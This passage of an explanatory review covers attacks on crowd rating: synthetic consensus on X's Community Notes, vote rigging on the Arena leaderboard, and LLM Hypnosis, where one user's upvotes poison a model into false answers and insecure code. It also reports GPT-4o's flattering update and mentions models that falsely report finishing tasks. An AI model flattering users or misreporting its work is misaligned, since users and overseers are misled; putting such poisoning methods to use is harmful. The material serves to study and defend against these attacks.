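Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which a group tries to get a weak note published. Bridging should prevent this, but the algorithm infers raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings. In principle, one group could control accounts that have disagreed in the past and have them all support the same note. The researchers call the result synthetic consensus.

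The researchers took X's published data up to January 2025 and selected notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change. They estimated how many extra ratings it would take to lift each note over the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

| Note's starting intercept | Added raters with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Added raters with viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
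|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure, 10.7% for notes in the lower half, assumes that the attackers have accounts across the full range of viewpoints. The accounts in its simulation reached only the narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because the researchers used a shortcut to choose the added ratings and may have overestimated how many each note needed.

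The attack worked best on mediocre notes and failed on those with the lowest scores. A low score doesn't mean that a note is false, since accurate notes can score badly when they divide raters. In the simulations, a handful of hostile ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold. X makes this slightly harder by keeping some notes up until their intercept falls below 0.39.

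Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30. Nearly all of this is for ten phone-verified accounts at $3 a month each, and the labour of rating adds only 50 cents. The estimate leaves out the work of building each account's rating history, which would cost more than the phone numbers if people did it by hand. But it also counts the full cost of the accounts toward one note, although an attacker could reuse them.

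The study also found that rating a note "not helpful" can occasionally raise its score. Suppose three raters with viewpoints of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 all call a note helpful. The line through their ratings is flat, so its height at viewpoint 0 is 1. A fourth rater, at −1, then calls the note unhelpful. The best-fitting line slopes upwards, and its height at 0 rises to about 1.9, because the line extends the growth in support towards the other side, where nobody has rated the note. Penalties make the real effect much smaller. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, which would keep a note like this one hidden.

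### X's checks for coordination

An attacker who reuses accounts is easier to detect, because those accounts repeatedly appear together on the same notes. X looks for such patterns, and in May 2025 it extended the search to coordination between note writers and raters, as BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports. X said it detects "anomalous correlations in ratings" and automatically prevents those ratings from helping a note reach "helpful" status.

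It's less clear whether this protects good notes from being marked down. Social Media Today writes that X treats coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user, whether the group supports a note or rejects it, but X's announcement mentions only notes reaching helpful status. Selvam and colleagues say that X sometimes drops suspicious ratings entirely, which would help against both kinds of coordinated rating. At other times, X recalculates the scores without the suspicious ratings and looks for notes whose scores change a lot.

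The search uses only public data, so outsiders can check its results, but attackers can also test their accounts against it. Honest people who follow the same topics will also rate many of the same notes, so a stricter test would discard more of their ratings.

X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must gather more ratings. This makes it harder to use the same accounts on many notes, but does little against an attack on one note. The minimum of four helpful ratings from each side doesn't help much against synthetic consensus either, because the attackers' accounts already appear to come from both sides.

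### Checking a note against a sample of contributors

Because contributors can choose which notes to rate, Selvam and colleagues' repair adds a check based on ratings that X requests. X asks contributors to rate particular notes through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed, and now calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Contributors can still rate whatever they like, so the check doesn't reduce the number of ratings.

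If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need to control about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample on average. At $3 per account, the cost of using ten accounts to rate a note would rise from about $30 to $3,000. The paper uses the 1% rate as an illustration and doesn't give the rate on X.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who doesn't mind which of many notes gets promoted. With 500 accounts, the attacker would have an average of five in each note's sample, but about 3% of samples would contain ten or more by chance. The attacker can also reuse the accounts, so the cost per promoted note falls with each success, although correlated-rater detection should make reuse riskier.

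Selvam and colleagues don't test the repair against simulated attacks, so the hundredfold increase is only a calculation. They also don't report how many good notes the check delays. A score based on a few requested ratings will often differ from the full score by chance, and a strict check would hold back notes for this reason alone. The check can stop X from showing a bad note, but it can't restore a good one that a group has marked down.

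### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

Another approach is to give careless or hostile raters less weight. The usual model corrects for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then treats what is left of everyone's ratings as equally informative. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number for each rater, ρᵤ, which measures how strongly that person's ratings follow the quality of the notes:

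predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The usual model sets ρᵤ to 1 for everyone. Suppose two notes have intercepts of 0.3 and −0.3. After removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint, we expect a rater with a ρᵤ of 1 to rate the first note 0.6 higher than the second. If ρᵤ is 0.5, we expect a gap of only 0.3, and if it is 0, the rater's judgments are unrelated to quality. Each rating's weight in a note's score is proportional to the rater's ρᵤ.

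The algorithm estimates ρᵤ from all the notes that a person has rated. If d is what remains of each rating after removing the global average, leniency and viewpoint, then

ρᵤ = (Σ d × iₙ + λ) / (Σ iₙ² + λ)

with any negative result set to 0. The constant λ, about 2.2 in this study, keeps people with few ratings close to 1. If someone rates at random, Σ d × iₙ stays near 0 and ρᵤ gradually falls. When all the notes have intercepts of 0.3 or −0.3, it takes about 24 ratings to reach one half. As in peer prediction, nobody needs to know the right answers.

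### Why predictable raters get too much weight

A simpler method would be to weight raters by their precision, as this gave the best estimates in Tsoukalas and Falk's model. But precision depends on how far a rater's ratings are from the truth, which nobody knows here. X could only measure how far they are from the algorithm's predictions, and weighting by that would reward people for being predictable.

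Raters who always support their own side, or who call every note helpful, are easier to predict than thoughtful raters who sometimes disagree with their own side. If the algorithm's predictions are typically off by 0.1 for a partisan and by 0.4 for a thoughtful rater, inverse-variance weighting gives the partisan 16 times as much weight.

Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights from real Community Notes ratings and found that the weights rose sharply as raters' viewpoints became more extreme, but ρᵤ was almost unrelated to extremity (rank correlation −0.075). A partisan can still have a high ρᵤ if they like their own side's good notes more than its bad ones.

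### How much the new weights help

Goyal and colleagues used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To check that ρᵤ measures a real trait, they split each person's ratings into random halves and estimated a simplified version of ρᵤ from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. So the trait seems to be stable, but measuring it well takes many ratings per person.

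They then tested how quickly each method settled on a note's score. They estimated scores from random samples of 20 to 160 ratings and compared them with the scores from a model trained about two days later. The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the usual method's accuracy. For example, it would need about 15 ratings, or 27% fewer, to match the usual method's accuracy with 20.

But the test compared each method's early scores with its own later ones. As Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, a method that quickly settled on the wrong score would do well. The test also included only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, far more than a typical note gets.

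The paper's own theory suggests a smaller saving. For raters who differ only in ρᵤ, equal weighting needs more ratings by a factor of

1 + (variance of ρᵤ) / (mean of ρᵤ)²

The fitted values of ρᵤ are mostly close to 1, with 1% of raters below 0.48 and 1% above 1.45. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 and a saving of only about 4%. The real differences between raters may be larger, because λ pulls the estimates towards 1. Some of the 26–40% may also come from the way the test measured accuracy.

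Goyal and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew each note's true quality. The new method reduced the squared error of the scores by 13% when a tenth of the raters were bad and by 37% when half were. This is better evidence that the weights improve accuracy, though the conditions were favourable because the bad raters ignored quality completely and the good ones all tracked it equally well.

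### Attacks on the weighted version

In one attack test, Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with simulated ones. A third of these attackers voted purely by viewpoint, a third voted at random, and a third rated everything helpful. Their average ρᵤ fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters averaged 1.00 to 1.12. A randomly chosen honest rater would have a higher ρᵤ than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time.

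A second test used coordinated attacks, which are harder to stop. The researchers created 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters with long records and clear viewpoints. Each group gave the lowest rating to an equal number of good notes from the other side. The new method reduced the damage in every case:

| Raters per group | Reduction in squared change | Average change, usual method | Average change, new method |
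|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 39% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 31% | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Goyal and colleagues report squared changes in the notes' scores, which make the benefit look larger. The last two columns show the square roots of these changes, in standard deviations of note quality. By this measure, the new method reduced the damage by 4% to 22%. They don't report how many of the attacked notes would have fallen below the publication threshold.

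They point out that someone could rate honestly for a long time and then use their good reputation against a few notes. Because ρᵤ depends on the person's whole record, a few dishonest ratings would barely reduce it. They suggest giving recent ratings more weight, which would make a reputation harder to exploit and let careless raters recover sooner.

New accounts are a further weakness because they start with a ρᵤ of about 1. An attacker whose accounts have lost influence could replace them with new ones. Goyal and colleagues consider starting everyone at 0 instead, so that people have to earn their influence. This would be safer, but honest newcomers would have little influence at first, and new notes would probably take longer to get reliable scores.

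A large enough group could also shift the quality scores that the algorithm uses to calculate everyone's ρᵤ. The reputation filter has the same weakness in Truong and colleagues' simulation. An expert who notices a flaw that most people miss could also lose influence until other raters come to agree.

### What the simulations leave out

None of the three studies tests the complete system that X uses. Truong and colleagues model the basic algorithm, its two main publication criteria and the reputation filter. Selvam and colleagues examine only the matrix factorization, using data from before X expanded its checks for coordination in May 2025. Goyal and colleagues compare their method with a simplified version of the algorithm that penalizes intercepts and viewpoints equally, whereas X penalizes intercepts five times as heavily. The attacks could therefore be harder to carry out on X than these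 results suggest.

The simulated attackers are also unrealistic in ways that affect the results. Truong and colleagues' hostile raters always know which notes are truly helpful, which makes them unusually effective. But the simulation picks these raters at random from the whole pool and has them rate the same mix of notes as everyone else. A real group could concentrate on one note and would need far fewer people, although X might detect such a group more easily.

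Selvam and colleagues' tests include no response to the attack. On X, a published note attracts more ratings, and a weak note can soon lose its published status. An attacker might then need extra accounts to keep it visible, but even a few hours of visibility may be enough if the post is spreading quickly.

Selvam and colleagues also have close ties to X. Four of the seven worked on Community Notes at xAI, and the first author had been an intern there. These ties helped them get the repair onto the live site before they published the attack. X's employees have little reason to exaggerate a flaw in their own system, so the results on the attack are fairly credible. They have more reason to be optimistic about the repair, so an independent group should test it, using the code X has released.

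The synthetic consensus attack depends on two features of Community Notes. Contributors can choose which notes to rate, so an attacker can bring many accounts to one note. X also publishes the ratings and the code, so an attacker can estimate each account's position on the viewpoint scale. The attack would be much harder if X assigned notes to raters and kept the ratings private. Researchers have also studied strategic voting on public leaderboards that rank language models.

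In Truong and colleagues' main result, hostile raters mark down the good notes they happen to see, without choosing targets or looking at other ratings. Assigning items at random wouldn't stop them if they made up a large enough share of the pool. But an organisation that assigns items could check raters against items of known quality instead of a consensus that the hostile raters help to create.

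Keeping the data private would also have made this research harder. All three groups relied on ratings that X had published, and Truong's and Goyal's groups needed no help from the company.

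## Tests of biased, fake and hostile raters in AI feedback

AI developers publish much less of their rating data than X does, so outsiders can't search it for hostile raters. The evidence on bad raters comes from companies' own accounts, public leaderboards where anyone can vote, and experiments. Nobody in these systems holds a stake, but some people still have far more influence than others, and the source of that influence depends on who can rate.

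### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI knows what it changed, but is less certain why the model became more flattering. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the thumbs data "likely" made things worse because users sometimes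 favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gives no results from training the same update without the thumbs data, which would directly test that data's effect. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weight of each signal can change which answer wins. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs data. The candid answer leads by 0.25 if the thumbs data make up 25% of the total reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they make up 40%.

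This failure happened in a deployed system, without fake accounts or collusion. As with Reddit's upvotes, people rewarded what they liked at the time. Their ratings had too much influence because OpenAI chose to weight them too heavily. Giving every user an equal say wouldn't have helped if most users shared a weakness for flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the launch partly shared the bias. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but such trials measure success partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are much the same signal OpenAI had used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add a sycophancy test and let concerns about behaviour block a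 launch even when the test results were good.

### What one hostile user can do

Unlike ChatGPT's users, the user simulated in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) was trying to change the model. This user couldn't write the model's answers, but could steer the model into giving a false answer some of the time and then upvote that answer. In the main experiments, the researchers mixed 200 examples from the hostile user with 1,800 ordinary ratings from a public dataset, then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the mixture.

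The table shows how often the trained model chose or gave the answer the hostile user wanted.

| What the user promoted | Questions with two options | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 51–65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer about the animals 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time, so the votes clearly had an effect. But guessing between two options would give 50%, so a figure of 51% or 53% means the model had stopped favouring the right answer without switching to the wrong one.

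The attack on facts mostly failed on the open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Even when 40% of 5,000 examples were hostile, the model went back to its original answers. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack on code worked better, perhaps because the model could already write both secure and insecure versions, and the votes only had to make the insecure one more common. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such tests would miss the attack.

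Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to cancel the attack.

This shows a weakness in measuring influence across a whole dataset. Suppose 10,000 users each supply one rating and a hostile user supplies 100. The effective number of raters is about 5,100 overall, which seems safe, but it is 1 for answers about the stock market if only the hostile user rates them. The hostile user gains influence by choosing the prompts, much as a voting ring on Steemit gains it by choosing a post. A developer needs to check how concentrated the ratings are on each subject as well as overall.

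So far, this attack has worked only in experiments on small open models, and the researchers don't know what safeguards commercial systems have. Most of their results depend on one training method, KTO, which learns directly from upvotes and downvotes without a separate reward model. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, the effect was about 11% on questions with two options and 5% on open ones. This is much weaker than the KTO results, though the paper calls it comparable.

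Real users sometimes reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a logged conversation in which someone got a model to break its safety rules and then gave it positive feedback. One case can't show how common this is. The user may simply have been pleased with the answers, but the effect on training would be the same as if the feedback were hostile.

### Rigging a public leaderboard

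Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better answer and then learns the models' names. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as reward modelling does, but scores each AI model rather than each answer.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that hiding the models' names offers little protection against people voting for a favourite. A simple classifier that used only the words in an answer could tell whether the answer came from a particular model about 95% of the time. They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes for one model whenever the classifier recognises it.

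| Change in the model's rank | Votes needed | Prompts the attacker must submit |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit around 60 prompts for every vote because the chosen model appears in few of the pairs. The paper says that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in its own results, pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125, probably in part because that model already had 77,509 votes.

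*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting even on pairs that don't include it. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models also slightly changes the scores of models that have competed against them. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore vote on every pair in whichever way helps the favourite. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred such votes could raise a model's rank. In one example with about 27,000 new votes, a small model rose one place under normal voting and 15 places when the attacker used this method.

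Neither group tried its attack on the live site. Their results show what an attacker could do with past votes and no effective defences, but they don't show that anyone has rigged the rankings.

### Defences and Arena's response

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Requiring people to log in and limiting how much each account can do would force an attacker to buy many accounts. But people who have to log in may vote differently, or not at all, because they are no longer anonymous.

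Arena could also reject prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, so the 45,000 prompts needed to go from second place to first would cost about $99,000. The rule wouldn't stop a company that can recognise its own model's answers without a classifier, for example by checking them against its records or by hiding a statistical mark in the text.

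Another defence compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their favourite wasn't in the pair, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. The researchers then added random errors to the published scores, so that anyone who followed them would stand out. Larger errors caught more attackers but also made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

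The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024. Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and some detection of malicious users, and by January 2025 it was adding login and a test to tell people from bots. Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the study shows that a careful attacker can look like an ordinary voter. Arena's three co-founders were among the paper's authors, which helped get the defences adopted but means the assessment of them isn't independent. The researchers also accept that no defence would stop someone rich enough to hire many real people to vote.

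### How few votes a ranking depends on

A close ranking can change without any cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, that set contained only two votes.

The top two models were versions of GPT-4. The second-placed version had lost one contest each to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without those two losses it came first. Surprising results like these change the scores most, as they do in a reward model.

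| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, because the researchers looked for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The swap between two similar versions of GPT-4 also makes little practical difference, except to someone who wants to advertise a first-place ranking.

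The paper suggests that MT-bench is steadier because experts judged it and its 80 questions were carefully written. But the version with AI judges is also much steadier than the public leaderboards, so expert judging can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also covers only six models, and the leading ones may have been further apart.

Careless voters can also affect the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues describe another study in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena's votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

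Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, argues that Arena's voters reward style over accuracy. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer saying that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise unpaid voters, and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste. The cake pan answer is factually wrong, but one example can't show how often voters make such mistakes.

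### Developers who choose what to enter

A developer can also get a better score without changing any votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Willison notes that Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one that did well on the leaderboard.

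Even if all 27 versions were equally good, some would score higher by luck. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. The published score would be biased even if all the voters were honest and independent.

Singh's team had an interest in the dispute because they had entered their own model and thought Arena was showing it to voters too rarely. Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as it liked if the site had room, and that larger companies submitted more. It also objected to an example in which the same model received scores of 1,069 and 1,054, because the margins of error overlapped. That is a fair answer to the claim that the two scores were substantially different, but margins of error of about 20 points also make it worthwhile to test many versions and publish the best.

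Arena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it planned improvements as a result of its discussions with the critics. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately, but if a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes can correct for a lucky score if Arena relies on them instead of the old ones, but not for the advantage of a model that its developer chose or trained to suit Arena's voters. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these private tests to help them improve their models, so its visitors can influence how a model behaves as well as where it ranks.

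By 2026, much more money depended on the votes. Arena announced on 8 October that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June. Arena sells detailed analyses of its users' feedback to AI developers and other companies, so it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. The Next Web (2026) calls the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models.

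Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, including whether they take actions nobody asked for or falsely report finishing a task. A voter who doesn't check the work could reward a false report because it looks like success.

### Annotators who use language models

Most of these attacks are harder when the developer recruits the annotators and assigns their prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues model annotators who lie to steer the finished AI, but this remains theoretical. The better-documented problem is that workers can have an AI do their tasks.

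For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten summaries of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy text cut that share by about half.

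In a later survey of participants recruited online, a similar share (34%) said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 2025).

All three studies are about writing, so their figures shouldn't be applied directly to preference data. Someone who only has to choose A or B saves less time by asking a language model than a writer does. But a click leaves no text to examine, so its use would be harder to detect.

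If annotators do paste their comparisons into the same model, they stop being separate raters. Suppose 100 annotators do equal amounts of work and 30 of them always submit the same model's choices. That model then has 30% of the weight, and the effective number of raters falls from 100 to about 10. The developer would still see 100 separate accounts, but the new AI would partly copy the preferences of a model that nobody chose as a rater.

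Ordinary attention checks are unlikely to catch AI respondents. These checks ask people to do something simple, such as choosing a particular option, to show they are reading the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Passing a check is therefore no longer good evidence of a human reader, since an AI doesn't get bored and skip the instructions. The experiment doesn't measure how many real respondents are AI.

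### Duplicate accounts, pay and rejection

Recruitment doesn't fully prevent people from using several accounts either. For *The Micro-Task Market for Lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood ran three surveys on Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2020 and judged 25–35% of the responses doubtful in quality. Some came from IP addresses that were used more than once in the same survey or that hid the respondent's location, although such responses became less common over the period. Others came from people who seemed to be joking.

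People in the same household or office may share an internet address, so a shared address doesn't prove that one person is behind two accounts. This evidence also comes from surveys, not AI feedback. But a worker with two accounts could get around a limit on comparisons per person, just as a large token holder gets around a cap by splitting tokens between wallets. The worker's motive would usually be extra pay, not control over the AI, but the developer would still count one person's judgment twice.

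Paying annotators per task encourages them to work quickly, and the fastest workers produce the largest share of the data. Unless the developer adjusts the weights, an annotator who spends 30 seconds on each comparison has four times the influence of one who works the same hours but spends two minutes on each, whether the faster annotator is skilled or just isn't reading.

Paying more per task may not make people more careful. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied the pay for sorting images and solving word puzzles on Mechanical Turk. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. But a quota, which paid workers only after they completed a set amount, produced better work for less money than paying for each item.

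The threat of rejection can affect quality too. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can refuse to pay for work they consider poor. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found signs that workers treat even a fixed payment as partly dependent on quality, because they think bad work might go unpaid. This can encourage care, but if workers expect the developer to reject minority answers, they face the same pressure as UMA's voters to guess the majority's choice.

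In the same experiments, bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where extra effort makes a difference. Bonuses would therefore probably help when raters check whether an AI's code runs or its sources exist, but do little when raters choose the friendlier of two greetings.

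## Methods for weighting raters in reward data, and how they tested

Developers can give careless annotators less weight, but those annotators are hard to identify because most comparisons have no known right answer.

### Estimating answers and reliability together

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both the right answers and each rater's accuracy from the same judgments. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority's answer to each question, and scores raters by how often they agree with that guess. It then estimates the answers again, counting accurate raters more heavily, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

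Suppose a rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 prefers answer A, while two raters with 0.6 prefer B. If their errors are independent and neither answer had an advantage beforehand, the probability that A is better is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

One good rater outvotes two weak ones. When the method updates the raters' scores, it credits the good rater with 0.8 of a correct answer and each weak rater with 0.2. The full version keeps a table for each rater showing how often they choose each possible answer, given the correct one, so it can allow for someone who declares too many ties.

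Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, combines this idea with the Bradley-Terry model. A rater of reliability e prefers A to B with probability

e × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − e) × (1 − σ(r(A) − r(B)))

At e = 1 this is the ordinary choice model, at 0.5 the rater's choices carry no information, and below 0.5 each choice counts as evidence for the option the rater rejected. All raters share one set of item scores, so the method can compare raters who never judged the same pair.

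The formula also limits the influence of surprising choices. Under the ordinary loss, a choice that the reward model gave a 5% chance produces a gradient of magnitude 0.95 on the scores. Under Crowd-BT, the magnitude is 0.27 if the rater's reliability is 0.9, and 0.02 if it is 0.6. Hostile raters therefore have much less influence when they contradict the model's confident predictions, but honest raters also find it harder to correct its confident mistakes.

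According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Crowd-BT needs some questions with known answers to set the initial reliabilities. The comparisons alone can't show which raters are reliable, because the formula fits the data equally well if we reverse every score and replace every reliability e with 1 − e.

### Tests on preference data

Two groups have tested these ideas on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared AI answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used Dawid and Skene's method to choose the preferred answer in each pair, then gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, built the Crowd-BT formula into training and updated their estimate of each annotator's reliability as training progressed.

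Both used DPO to train language models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, after a correction for length.

| Study | Model trained | Ordinary DPO | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang, Zong and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
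| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |

The improvements are consistent but modest, and Qwen's gain wasn't statistically significant. On a second benchmark with harder questions, Qwen's score fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

It's less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters are good. In their main tests, Cao and colleagues had no annotator identities, so they treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. Mistral still improved from 28.5% to 35.5%, a larger gain than it made on MultiPref, where each of 227 annotators had a separate reliability. The datasets differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but much of the benefit may come from giving less weight to individual labels that look wrong, whoever supplied them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes this approach explicitly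 by assigning a reliability to each comparison instead of each rater.

Huang, Zong and colleagues' method also changed which pairs the model learned from. Simple averaging classed 12% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, which can't be used for training. With the reliability estimates, 29% were ties. Removing the annotators' least confident choices instead gave Llama 36.1%, so discarding doubtful data doesn't explain the whole gain. A closer comparison would discard the same number of pairs, choosing those on which annotators were most evenly split, without estimating anyone's reliability.

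Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record instead. This means "annotator 3" could be several people. The method still helped, which is useful for developers with incomplete records but provides little evidence about rater weights.

Reliability is also hard to estimate for annotators who label few items. Huang, Zong and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest scores on MultiPref had mostly labelled very few pairs. Estimation is harder still when annotators choose between only two options, as they do in most AI preference data. In tests on questions with right answers, *REALM* (2026) closely estimated the reliability of good annotators when there were many options, but on a two-option task it estimated 0.28 for an annotator whose true value was 0.9.

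*Finding the Signal in the Spam* tested several methods on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. The plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best reliability method ordered 79.2% correctly. The dataset's creators had already used easy questions to remove careless workers, which left little to correct. When the researchers added large numbers of simulated spammers, the plain model became much less accurate, while the reliability methods declined less.

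### Questions with known answers

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by mixing in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two requirements for these questions. Their answers must be clear, because otherwise a wrong choice could be an honest difference of opinion. They must also look like the other questions, or raters will be careful only when they recognise a test.

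The researchers found such questions by running an existing reward model and keeping the pairs on which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, human labels matched the model on over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They compared these questions with the usual attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 annotators. Passing the realistic questions predicted accuracy on the rest of the work better than passing the usual checks did.

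This selection method can carry over the old model's biases. If the reward model confidently scores longer answers higher, an annotator who prefers a short, correct answer will fail the test. The researchers suggest having human experts check the questions before use.

The study used the questions to monitor annotators and award bonuses, not to weight raters, and published tests of using such questions to set weights on preference data are hard to find. One practical obstacle is that estimating a rater's accuracy precisely takes many questions. If a rater with a true accuracy of 80% answers 20 questions, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Under a common formula, explained below, that rater would get more than twice as much weight with an estimate of 89% as with an estimate of 71%.

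Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. With more test questions, a careful annotator is less likely to miss a bonus through bad luck, so they can relax until they are only just above the pass mark. The paper proves that, because of this, extra questions improve monitoring much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

### How a minority loses its weight

Suppose seven annotators like brief answers and three like detailed ones. The two groups agree on 60% of pairs, where one answer is plainly better, and disagree on the rest. A method that scores annotators against the consensus might give the majority an accuracy of 0.9, because they sometimes make mistakes. It would give the minority 0.6, even though none of them was careless.

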